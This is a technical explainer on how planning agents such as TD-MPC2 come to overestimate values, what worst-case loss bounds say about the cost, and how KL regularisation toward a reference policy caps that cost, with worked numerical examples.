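# Bounding the harm from overestimated values in model-based reinforcement learning

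## How a planning agent comes to overestimate value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and it can use those predictions to simulate courses of action before choosing one. Simulation takes a lot of computation and its errors build up, so these agents often simulate only a few steps ahead. They rely on a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, for everything after that.

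A planning agent's value estimates are often too high for some plans. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one of these, and may then earn less reward than a more cautious agent would. One family of remedies, regularised policy learning, keeps the learned behaviour close to a reference behaviour, usually the one that produced the training data. How well this protects the agent depends on where the errors come from and how they reduce reward.

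### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a numerical reward r and the next state s′. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward its forward speed. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 100.

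Two functions express what a policy is worth. V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The agent knows neither and has to estimate them from experience. It could wait until the end of a long run and add up the rewards, but most agents use temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate after a single step by comparing it with a later estimate. The target of the correction is

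y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The update moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards y. Suppose that Q(s, a) is 10, the agent receives a reward of 1, and its estimate at the next step is 12. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, and a step size of 0.1 raises the old estimate to 10.29. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate trains another. An error at s′ passes to s by the same route, and from s to the states that lead there.

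### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this type, takes a′ to be the action with the highest estimated value. Choosing the highest estimate introduces an upward bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a state has two actions, each truly worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability, so both are right on average. The four equally likely pairs are (9, 9), (9, 11), (11, 9) and (11, 11), and their maxima are 9, 11, 11 and 11. The average maximum is 10.5, so the agent overestimates the state's value by 0.5 on average.

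The argument goes back to *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993), in which Thrun and Schwartz identified "a systematic overestimation of utility values" as a prime reason why reinforcement learning failed when combined with neural networks and similar approximators. For errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε, they showed that the target can be too high by as much as γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.33 for two actions and 0.81 for ten. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If one action were worth 10 and the other 5, errors of at most one point could not change which action ranked highest, and the maximum would be right on average.

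Overestimation can occur even without random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the highest estimate that holds for errors of any origin. If m actions all have the true value V, and the errors sum to zero but have a mean square of C > 0, then the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(m − 1)). They also demonstrated the effect without any randomness by fitting polynomials to exact values at a few states, using a different set of states for each of ten actions. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the sampled states perfectly but did worse between them.

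Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. If every state added the same half point of bias and the noise never averaged out, the error e would satisfy e = γ(e + 0.5), which gives e = 49.5 at γ = 0.99. One established fix, Double Q-learning, chooses the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, so an overestimate in the first set does not count twice. Another fix takes the lower of two estimates, which is a simple form of pessimism. In the example above, the lower of two independent estimates of the same action averages 9.5, which is too low.

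### One decision of TD-MPC2

A robot's actions, such as torques, are continuous, so an agent cannot list them all to find the best one. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a widely used agent that searches by sampling instead. It learns a world model (an encoder, a model of how states change and a model of rewards), a Q function and a policy. On a standard task, it chooses an action as follows.

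1. The encoder turns the observed state into a latent state z, a list of 512 numbers.
2. The planner draws 512 candidate action sequences. The learned policy supplies 24 of them, and the rest come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the previous step's plan, shifted forward by one step.
3. For each candidate, the world model predicts three steps: three rewards and the latent states that follow.
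4. The planner scores the candidate as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃), where z₃ is the last predicted state and a₃ is the action that the learned policy proposes there.
5. The planner keeps the 64 best candidates, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and moves the distribution to their weighted average. It goes through steps 2 to 5 six times, or eight times when the action has 20 or more components.
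6. The agent draws a sequence from the final distribution, executes its first action, observes the new state and starts again.

A horizon longer than three steps would let the model's errors compound and make good sequences rarer among the samples, but such a short horizon makes the planner rely heavily on Q. With a steady reward and γ = 0.99, the three simulated rewards make up about 3% of a candidate's score and the value estimate makes up the other 97%. The weights increase this reliance because TD-MPC2 multiplies the score by 0.5 and then takes the exponential, so a final value that is 4 points too high makes a candidate's weight about seven times as large.

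Keeping the best 64 of 512 action sequences is a maximisation over estimates, so the estimates it selects tend to be too high. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in this family of agents, an overestimated Q can give too much weight to poor action sequences, and a policy that imitates the result will learn the mistake. As a partial safeguard, TD-MPC2 trains five Q functions and uses the lower of two drawn at random for each value target. But it uses the mean of two when it plans (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the scores that determine its actions lack this pessimism.

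### The training loop and policy mismatch

Training alternates between acting and learning. The planner acts, and the agent stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer with room for a million entries. The agent then draws short stretches of past experience from the buffer and uses them to improve its parts together. The dynamics model learns to predict the next latent state and the reward model the reward. The Q function moves towards the temporal-difference target

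y = r + γ Q(s′, p(s′))

where p is the learned policy, and a slowly updated copy of Q supplies the value on the right. The policy in turn learns to propose actions to which Q gives a high value, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.

The planner chose the action a stored in the buffer, but the target is computed with an action from the learned policy. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), who introduced the first version of the agent in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, wanted the value of the best action in s′, but finding that action by planning would have required a full search for every target. Chang and colleagues count 256 such searches for each training update with default settings. Hansen and colleagues therefore used a policy network instead of the search. They observed even then that the network performed worse than the planner on complex tasks, but judged it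 good enough for learning values.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, traced persistent overestimation to this arrangement, which they called policy mismatch because the planner collects the data while Q estimates the value of the learned policy. The learned policy's actions may be out-of-distribution, meaning that the buffer rarely or never contains them for a given state. Nothing in training then constrains Q's estimates for those actions. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and extends it to the world model, which also has little training on the policy's own actions. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, reasoned that the planner and the policy are unlikely to converge on their own in high-dimensional problems, because the policy climbs to a nearby peak of Q while the planner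 searches more widely.

For example, let s′ be the last state of an episode, where action A gives a reward of 20 and action B gives 5. The planner predicts both rewards correctly and takes A. The Q function correctly assigns 20 to A but assigns 30 to B, which is 25 too high, so the learned policy proposes B. If the step from s to s′ gives a reward of 1, the target for s is 1 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.7. The true return from s is 5.95 under the learned policy and 20.8 under the planner, so the target is too high for either. Each further episode adds another record of A to the buffer and none of B.

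The mismatch affects the agent's decisions in a second way. In step 4 above, the learned policy also picks the final action at which the planner evaluates Q. The planner can avoid a bad action within its three steps, but for the value of everything after them it relies on the Q estimate, which the mismatch has distorted.

### Why the error can outlast the data

An ordinary online agent tends to correct its overestimates. If Q is too high for some action, the agent takes that action, earns less than expected, and lowers the estimate in later updates. Underestimates last longer because the agent avoids the action and learns nothing new about it. *DisCor* (2020) calls this interplay of data collection and error correction "corrective feedback" and argues that bootstrapping can make it fail. The reward in a target is real, but the rest of the target is another estimate, which may be wrong, so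 training on data from the latest policy does not guarantee that errors are corrected.

Planning further weakens the correction that comes from visiting overvalued states. Lin and colleagues illustrated this with a world of six states, two of them terminal, in which the agent knows all the rewards but overestimates the value of one terminal state. A planner that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always takes the best path, collects a reward of 10, and never visits the overvalued state, so the error remains. When the same agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to choose the worse terminal state. A greedy agent that followed Q alone would have gone to the overvalued state at once and corrected its value. The example shows only that planning delays the correction, because the planner does reach the overvalued state when it starts on the right. Lin and colleagues' stronger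 claim, that errors build up over training faster than visits remove them, relies on a bound they described as quite loose.

A planner corrects some errors faster than a plain policy would, but it leaves uncorrected the errors about actions that its simulation shows to be bad and that the learned policy still prefers. When the three simulated rewards do not reveal a problem, the planner pursues an inflated value at the horizon as a greedy agent would, and the visit supplies the missing data. The planner's many random samples also take the agent to places that its policy would not have proposed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports an experiment in which Q functions from TD-MPC2 evaluated a stronger agent's behaviour. Those trained without a planner greatly underestimated its value, while those trained with one underestimated it much less.

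### Three sources of error

Maximisation error arises when an agent uses the same estimates to choose among options and to evaluate its choice. It occurs even where data are plentiful, and it shrinks as the estimates become more precise. Double Q-learning and taking the lower of two estimates are both meant to reduce it.

Out-of-distribution queries produce a different type of error, one that more data from the same planner may not reduce. In the example with A and B, a thousand more episodes could leave the estimate of 30 for B unchanged. (A neural network shares its parameters across actions, so training on A may shift the estimate for B, but nothing ensures that it shifts towards 5.) These errors are not biased towards either sign. They become overestimates because training pushes the learned policy towards actions with high Q, and so towards actions where the error is positive. Because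 maximisation selects among the errors that mismatch produces, the effects of the two are hard to tell apart in a trained agent.

Model error is error in the predicted rewards and states, and it would mislead a planner even if Q were exact. Researchers long treated it as the main obstacle for agents that plan, but two findings suggest that it is not the only one. When Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent with a similar architecture that normally acts without search, performance fell on most tasks even though MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study by Palenicek and colleagues, in which longer simulated rollouts brought diminishing gains for value learning even with a perfect model. Neither result shows that model error is harmless, and penalizing the learned policy does not improve the model's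 predictions.

### Value error and harm

Value error is the estimated value minus the true value of a policy, so it depends on which policy is meant. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) measures overestimation against the policy that is greedy with respect to the current estimates. A planning agent's error can be measured against either its learned policy or its planner. If Q estimates a state's value at 80, but the learned policy would earn 50 from there and the planner 90, the estimate is 30 too high for the learned policy and 10 too low for the planner. Lin and colleagues compared estimates with the learned policy's returns, while Chang and colleagues compared them with the returns of the policy that acts, so their figures measure different quantities.

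Harm is the true return that the agent loses by acting on wrong values, relative to a stated comparison policy. Even a large value error can be harmless if it leaves the order of the actions unchanged, as the 49.5 points of inflation computed earlier would, since they would apply equally to every action. But if two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, overestimating the second by only 0.2 makes the agent choose it and lose 0.1. Van Hasselt and colleagues drew this distinction and added that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better than others.

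### Staying close to a reference policy

Regularised policy learning changes what the learned policy maximises. In each state it seeks the policy π with the highest value of

expected Q(s, a) under π − β KL(π ‖ μ)

Here μ is the reference policy, and the regularisation strength β sets how strongly π is penalised for departing from it. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ μ), is the average of log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) over the actions that π takes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows without limit as π favours actions that μ almost never takes. In a planning agent, μ is typically the planner's behaviour recorded in the replay buffer, which comes from many past versions of the planner.

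The problem has an exact solution:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions (an integral for continuous ones) and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute Q(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s) Z(s)/μ(a|s)) into the objective. It becomes β log Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. The solution takes the reference policy and tilts it towards actions with high estimated value. Adding a constant to every Q changes nothing, because the constant cancels in Z. An action to which μ gives zero probability keeps zero probability, however high its estimate.

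In the example with A and B, suppose that μ takes A 95% of the time and B 5%. The estimated values are still 20 for A and 30 for B, and the true values are still 20 and 5.

| β | Probability of B | True return | Value error | Harm relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 18.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

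The error in Q(s′, B) is 25 in every row. Regularisation reduces the harm by making the policy act on that error less often. It also reduces the value error that flows back to earlier states, because the target gives B less weight. A β of 2 has almost no effect here because the gap between the two estimates is 10, five times as large. The strength of regularisation needed depends on the scale of the agent's values and on the size of their errors, which is unknown. The loss also depends on the comparison policy. At β = 10, it is 1.9 when measured against always taking A, instead of 1.1. These figures hold Q fixed, whereas in a running agent the 5% of visits to B would gradually lower the estimate of 30.

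Serra-Gomez and colleagues used this objective to place existing agents on one scale. TD-MPC2 sits at β = 0, where the policy is trained to maximise Q with no penalty for departing from the planner. As β approaches infinity, the policy only imitates the planner, and Q no longer directly affects its training. Their version also subtracts the penalty inside the value target, so Q includes the penalties for future departures from μ. Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary target and used the penalty only in training the policy. In all these agents, the planner still chooses the action the robot executes, and the penalty affects that choice only through the candidates the policy proposes and the values Q learns.

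## Proofs of how much a wrong value estimate can cost a planner

At β = 0, nothing keeps the agent close to its data, and it chooses the actions with the highest estimated value. Several proofs use the largest error in the value estimate to bound how much return the agent can lose as a result. Below, ξ is the largest difference, at any state, between the estimated value and the optimal value V*, the return of the best possible policy, and ε is the largest difference between the estimated value and the true value of the learned policy. The worked numbers use γ = 0.99 and H = 3, as in TD-MPC2, and rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100.

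### One step of lookahead

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) considered an agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected r + γV(s′), where V is its value estimate and γ is the discount factor. They proved that if V is within ξ of the optimal value in every state, the agent earns at most 2γξ/(1 − γ) less than an optimal one. They credited a slightly looser version to a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas.

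To prove the bound, let a be the best action in some state and b the action the agent takes, so b's estimated value is at least as high as a's. The estimate may overrate the states that follow b by up to ξ and underrate those that follow a by up to ξ. Discounting multiplies both errors by γ because they lie one step ahead, so b is worse than a by at most 2γξ. Let L be the agent's greatest loss from any state. Starting from the state where the loss is greatest, the agent loses at most 2γξ by its first choice and at most γL afterwards. So L ≤ 2γξ + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γξ/(1 − γ).

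At γ = 0.99 the coefficient on ξ is 198, or roughly two errors' worth of loss per step over the hundred steps that discounting leaves. A small example reaches this limit. In state 1, an agent can wait, for a reward of 0.302, or leave for state 2, for a reward of 0.5. State 2 pays 0.5 at every step for ever. The optimal value is 50 in both states, but the agent estimates 50.1 for state 1 and 49.9 for state 2, so ξ is 0.1. Waiting scores 0.302 + 0.99 × 50.1 = 49.901 and leaving scores 0.5 + 0.99 × 49.9 = 49.901. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, it waits for ever and earns 30.2. The loss of 19.8 is exactly 198ξ, so no proof that uses only ξ can offer a smaller coefficient. (The example holds the estimates fixed, whereas a learning agent would soon correct them.)

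*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the bound pessimistic but finite. When rewards have a ceiling, being finite does not make the bound useful, because the agent could lose at most 100 however wrong its value estimates were. The bound is informative only if ξ is below about 0.5 on that 100-point scale.

### Several steps of lookahead

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, extended the result to an agent that simulates H steps before it consults the value function. Their agent, LOOP, resembles TD-MPC2 in that it plans with a learned model and learns its values through a separate policy. Its loss against the optimal policy is at most

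2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + εₚ/2 + γᴴξ]

where C depends on the error of the world model and εₚ is the most by which the chosen plan's simulated score falls short of the best available score. The value term comes from the same argument as before. The estimate now enters H steps ahead, so choosing the wrong plan costs at most 2γᴴξ. The agent carries out the plan and chooses again H steps later, which puts 1 − γᴴ in the denominator where the greedy bound has 1 − γ.

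With three steps, the coefficient on ξ is about 65, a third of the greedy agent's 198, and the coefficient on εₚ is about 34. The model term is much larger. Sikchi and colleagues measured model error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. If this is at most εₘ, and value estimates can reach 100, the model term is 19,800εₘ. An error of 1% in the model's probabilities therefore makes the bound vacuous. TD-MPC2's model predicts a single next state, so in a deterministic environment any error in that prediction, however small, gives a total variation of 1.

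Sikchi and colleagues presented the theorem as a trade-off in which lookahead reduces the agent's dependence on the value function but adds a dependence on the model. This holds when lookahead is compared with a greedy agent that has a perfect model, as they did. If the agents being compared share one imperfect model and the value ceiling is the largest possible return, the trade-off disappears from the bound. C then simplifies so that the model term equals 2γεₘ/(1 − γ)² at every horizon, and lengthening the horizon from one step to three shrinks the value term without increasing the model term.

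### A reduction of two thirds or of two per cent

Lin and colleagues summarised the benefit of planning as a factor of at least γᴴ⁻¹, which is 0.98 for three steps. In an appendix they gave the full ratio between the two coefficients on ξ, γᴴ⁻¹(1 − γ)/(1 − γᴴ), which is 0.33. The full ratio describes the theorem better because it includes both effects that looking further ahead has in the proof. The value error arrives two steps later, which reduces its weight by 2%, and the agent makes one choice every three steps, while the greedy agent makes three. The factor γᴴ⁻¹ leaves out the second effect, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

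That second effect depends on a simplifying assumption in Sikchi and colleagues' proof, that the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again. TD-MPC2 plans again after every action, and the smaller factor is correct for such an agent. Planning H steps and executing one amounts to acting greedily on a value function that H − 1 steps of planning have improved. With an exact model and an exhaustive search, each of those steps multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a standard property that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Replacing ξ with γᴴ⁻¹ξ in the greedy bound gives 2γᴴξ/(1 − γ), or 194ξ.

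A variation on the waiting example confirms that an agent can lose this much. States 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a corridor that ends in state 3. The reward is 0.5 for moving forward or staying in state 3, and 0.306 for waiting in state 0. The optimal value is 50 in every state, but the agent estimates 50.1 for state 2 and 49.9 for state 3. Its other estimates are correct. From state 0, a three-step plan that never waits ends in the undervalued state 3, while a plan that waits once and then moves twice ends in the overvalued state 2 and scores very slightly higher. An agent that carries out this second plan in full loses 0.194. An agent that replans after the first action is still in state 0 and faces the same choice, so it keeps waiting, and its losses add up to 19.4, which exceeds LOOP's bound of 6.5.

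Lin and colleagues attributed TD-MPC2's success on some tasks, despite large overestimates, to its reduced reliance on value accuracy. For an agent that replans at every step, the proof supports a reduction of only 2%, which is too small to explain much. A more likely reason is that errors in practice seldom line up as they do in the corridor.

### Errors measured against the learned policy

Both bounds measure error from the optimal value, but TD-MPC2 trains its Q function to estimate the value of the learned policy. If that policy is poor, a perfect estimate of its value is far from V*, and ξ is large although the agent has made no estimation error at all. To connect the two, Lin and colleagues used a classic result on approximate policy iteration. In this procedure, the agent estimates the value of its current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy for the estimate, and repeats.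 After many rounds, the policy's loss against the optimum is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)²

With exact estimates, each round would multiply the policy's largest shortfall from the optimum by at most γ. Errors in the estimate can add at most 2γε/(1 − γ) per round, by reasoning like that of Singh and Yee. This limit is the shortfall at which the two effects cancel, 2γε/(1 − γ)², or 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. The second division by 1 − γ is typical of repeated improvement. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) also obtains one, by applying the greedy bound to an estimate from policy iteration.

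In Theorem 3.1, Lin and colleagues use this result in LOOP's bound. The learned policy can fall short of the optimum by up to 19,800ε and the estimate can be wrong by a further ε, so ξ can be as large as 19,801ε. Multiplying by 65 gives a loss of up to about 1.3 million times the value error. The table assumes that the model and the planner are exact. It lists each bound's coefficient and the value error above which that bound exceeds 100, the largest possible loss.

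| Agent and source | Error | Coefficient | Vacuous above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one step (Singh and Yee) | ξ | 198 | 0.51 |
| Plans three steps and executes all three (Sikchi and colleagues) | ξ | 65 | 1.5 |
| Plans three steps and executes one | ξ | 194 | 0.52 |
| Learned policy after many rounds of policy iteration | ε | 19,800 | 0.005 |
| Planner after many rounds, Theorem 3.1 (Lin and colleagues) | ε | 1.3 million | 0.00008 |

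The theorem shows that the planner's loss goes to zero as the value error does, if the model and the search are also accurate. But it guarantees nothing unless every value estimate is correct to within one millionth of the scale.

Much of the 1.3 million comes from how the proof joins the two results, treating the learned policy's shortfall as an arbitrary error that could mislead the planner at every choice. But the planner can imitate the learned policy during the simulated steps, and will depart from it only for a plan that scores higher. With an exact model and search, each such departure can lose at most 2γᴴε because of value error, so a planner that replans at every step earns at most 194ε less than the learned policy. Adding the learned policy's own shortfall of 19,800ε gives a total just under 20,000ε, which is about 65 times smaller than the theorem's figure but still useless for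 a neural network. The 194ε bound is more useful because it compares the planner with the learned policy, which isolates the loss added by planning on wrong values. If the estimates are within 0.1 of the learned policy's true values, the planner earns at most 19.4 points less than it would by simply following that policy.

### Whether the planner and the learned policy must drift apart

Theorem 4.1 of Lin and colleagues concerns the gap δₖ, the largest amount by which the planner's return exceeds the learned policy's in round k of training. In terms of the previous round's quantities,

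δₖ ≤ [2C + εₚ + (1 + γᴴ)δₖ₋₁ + 2γ(1 + γᴴ⁻¹)εₖ₋₁/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γᴴ)

At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the bound multiplies the previous gap by about 66 and the previous value error by about 13,200. Lin and colleagues concluded that we should always expect a relatively large gap, because errors accumulate from round to round. A large gap would keep the learned policy's actions out of the buffer, which would preserve the overestimates. The bound is loose, as they conceded, because it uses the largest error at any state.

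A bigger problem than the bound's looseness is that its growth is no evidence that the gap grows, because an upper bound is equally compatible with no gap. Suppose that every value estimate, the model and the search are exact. The theorem still allows the gap to grow 66-fold in each round, so a gap of 1 could become 66 and then 4,400, on a scale that stops at 100. Yet exact policy iteration converges. As Chen and colleagues set out, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The planner's return lies between the learned policy's return and the optimum, so the true gap after k rounds is at most 100γᵏ, which is below 37 after a hundred rounds and below 0.005 after a thousand.

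The multiplier is large mostly because the gap is a poor measure of the learned policy's shortfall. Three steps of planning may recover as little as 3% of that shortfall, so the shortfall could be 34 when the gap is only 1. If the next round's planner recovered nearly all of it, the gap would jump to about 33 without any error, then fall as the policy improved.

The proof also has a weak step near the end, where it bounds how much the learned policy's value changes between rounds. It cites a lemma that bounds how much worse a new policy can be than the old one, but applies that bound to a term for how much better the new policy is. With exact estimates the bound is zero, yet exact policy iteration does improve the policy. The inequality still holds, at least when the model and the search are exact, because the shortfall argument of the previous paragraph gives smaller coefficients on both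 the gap and the value error. However, the paper draws an unsupported inference from it. A further theorem derives a minimum difference between the two policies from the size of the gap, which requires knowing that the gap is large. Only measurements, such as the paper's training runs at horizons of 1 and 3, could show that errors do accumulate.

### What the proofs assume

All these results require a limit on the value error at every state, or at every state and action. Singh and Yee worked with finite sets of both, where an agent could in principle visit each entry of a table and correct it. A neural network covers a continuous space and extrapolates wherever it has no data, so its largest error may be finite, but nobody can measure it. Singh and Yee pointed out that even in the finite case, ξ is impossible to compute in practice because it depends on the unknown V*. As a computable substitute,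 they offered the largest change that one exact planning update would make to any estimate, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that division multiplies the loss bound by another factor of 100, and an agent with a neural network can compute the changes only at the states it samples.

The proofs also assume that the rewards are known. Lin and colleagues considered this reasonable in most training settings, but TD-MPC2 plans with rewards that its own model predicts. Singh and Yee showed that if every predicted reward is within η of the truth, the greedy bound grows by 2η/(1 − γ), or 200η when γ = 0.99. A systematic error of 0.01 in the predicted rewards could therefore lower the return by 2 points. The limit η must again hold at every state and action, including those the reward model has never seen.

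LOOP's theorem and both theorems of Lin and colleagues also assume that value estimates stay within a fixed range. The temporal-difference update doesn't enforce this range, so a network trained on its own outputs can produce estimates above any return the task allows. Clipping the estimates at 100 can restore the assumption, but the network can still assign a value of 100 to a worthless action.

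Policy iteration adds the assumption that each round produces the policy that is greedy for the current estimate in every state. An agent such as TD-MPC2 instead adjusts its policy network gradually while the estimates are still changing, and the network may be unable to represent the greedy policy. One could count the difference as an additional error in each round, but that error would also need a bound in every state.

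### Clear decisions and average errors

Real losses are usually far below these bounds, partly because the best action is often much better than the others. Singh and Yee also proved a version of the bound for an agent that knows neither rewards nor transitions and picks the action with the highest Q. If every Q estimate is within ξ of the optimal value, the true value of the agent's action is at most 2ξ below that of the best action. The agent therefore chooses correctly wherever the best action is better than all others by more than 2ξ. Its total loss is at most 2ξ times the discounted number of visits to states where the gap is 2ξ or less. This bound would be 200ξ if every state had such a small gap, but 10ξ if these states made up one visit in twenty.

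This relief is weaker for robots with continuous actions, because some torque is always almost as good as the best one and the best never has a clear lead, although choosing a close neighbour also loses little value. Frequent control weakens it further. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data* that differences between action values shrink in proportion to the time step, since an action matters less the sooner the next one replaces it. Halving the time step therefore halves these differences but not a fixed estimation error. It also raises the equivalent per-step discount to about 0.995 and doubles the worst-case coefficient from 200 to 400.

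A second line of work replaces the largest error with an average over the training data, which is closer to what training reduces. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this for agents that look several steps ahead. It measures how far each new policy falls short of the best lookahead policy, averaged over the states that training samples. As the lookahead lengthens, the weight on this error shifts from a term in 1/(1 − γ)² to one in 1/(1 − γ), or from 10,000 towards 100 when γ = 0.99. However, the bound also multiplies the average by a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often some policy might visit a state than it appears in the training data. Sikchi and colleagues gave a similar version of their theorem, but it averages only the model error and keeps the largest value error at any state.

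The coefficient can be large enough to cancel the benefit of averaging. In the earlier example, action A has a correct estimate of 20, while action B has an estimate of 30 and a true value of 5. If the buffer holds 9,999 records of A for each record of B, the average error over the buffer is 25/10,000, or 0.0025, and the estimates look almost perfect. But a policy that always takes B has an error of 25, which is 10,000 times the average, and earns 15 points less than one that always takes A. If the buffer holds no record of B, the average error is zero and the coefficient is infinite.

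## Proofs that staying close to a reference policy caps the loss

In the example with 9,999 records of action A for each record of action B, an agent loses 15 points only if it always takes B, and a KL penalty discourages that shift. With the same estimates of 20 for A and 30 for B, and β = 2, the regularised policy raises B's probability from 0.01% to 1.5% and loses 0.22 points relative to the buffer's behaviour. For a single decision, a general cap on this loss follows from standard results in three steps.

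### The cap for one decision

Let Q(a) be the estimated value of an action, q(a) its true value, and e(a) = Q(a) − q(a) the error. E_μ is the average over actions from the reference policy μ, and E_π is the average over actions from the regularised policy π.

First, π maximises estimated value minus the penalty. The reference policy is one of the candidates and has a penalty of zero, so

E_π Q − β KL(π ‖ μ) ≥ E_μ Q

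Second, substituting Q = q + e and rearranging gives

E_μ q − E_π q ≤ E_π e − E_μ e − β KL(π ‖ μ)

The left side is the harm relative to μ. The right side is how much more π's value is overestimated than μ's, minus the penalty for deviating from μ.

The third step uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which limits how much an average can change between two distributions. For any function f of the action,

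E_π f ≤ KL(π ‖ μ) + log E_μ exp(f)

Setting f = (e − E_μ e)/β and multiplying by β makes the KL terms cancel:

harm ≤ β log E_μ exp((e − E_μ e)/β)

The inequality follows from the exact solution of the regularised problem. Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that, for any score f and with β = 1, the largest possible value of E_π f − KL(π ‖ μ) is log E_μ exp(f).

The cap becomes simpler if the errors are sub-Gaussian under μ, which means that log E_μ exp(t(e − E_μ e)) is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Errors with a bell-shaped distribution satisfy this with σ equal to their standard deviation, and errors confined to a range satisfy it with σ equal to half the width of the range. Setting t = 1/β gives

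harm ≤ σ²/(2β)

Doubling the regularisation strength halves this cap. Adding the same constant to every estimate leaves it unchanged, because the formula subtracts the average error. Errors at actions that μ never takes also have no effect. For an action that μ takes with a small probability p, an overestimate of x starts to matter when x approaches β log(1/p), which is 4.6β at p = 1% and 13.8β at p = one in a million. Rare actions are therefore safer than common ones with the same error, provided that errors do not grow faster than β log(1/p) as actions become rarer. Heavy-tailed errors can make the exponential average infinite, in which case the cap gives no guarantee.

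### One overrated action in a hundred

Suppose the reference policy μ chooses each of 100 actions with equal probability. Ninety-nine are worth 1 and have correct estimates, while the last is worth −5 but is estimated at 5. The reference policy earns 0.94 on average. A greedy agent takes the overrated action and earns −5, a loss of 5.94 relative to μ.

| β | Probability of the overrated action | Harm relative to μ | Cap |
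|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 5.94 | none |
| 0.5 | 97% | 5.75 | 7.60 |
| 1 | 36% | 2.07 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

At β = 0.5 the cap is vacuous, since no policy can lose more than 5.94. The cap exceeds the harm in every row because it depends only on the errors, not on the true values. The overrated action has an error of 10, but its true value is 6 below the others, so its estimate is only 4 above theirs. The Donsker–Varadhan step would be exact if π were μ tilted by the errors alone. That happens when all actions have the same true value, but then no policy can do any harm.

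The cap can be tighter if it uses the distribution of the errors as well as their range. These errors lie between 0 and 10, so the range alone gives σ = 5 and a cap of 1.25 at β = 10. The exponential formula gives 0.07 because it also accounts for the error's frequency, which is one action in a hundred.

### From one decision to a whole run

A policy that makes slightly worse choices at every step also ends up in different states. The performance difference lemma, another standard result, accounts for both effects. Suppose an agent follows π for k steps and μ from then on. Following π for one more step changes its return by γᵏ times the difference between E_π Q^μ and E_μ Q^μ in the state it has reached, where Q^μ is the true value of an action when μ makes all later choices. Adding up these changes from k = 0 onwards gives the difference in return between π and μ. The total loss is therefore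 a discounted sum of single-decision losses, and if each is at most c, the total is at most c/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100. Suppose the agent faces the same hundred actions at every step, with rewards of 1 and −5. The reference policy earns 94 in total, and the greedy agent earns −500. With β = 10, the regularised policy earns 91.1, which is 2.9 less than the reference policy and within the cap of 7.0 on the loss. For sub-Gaussian errors, the cap is 50σ²/β.

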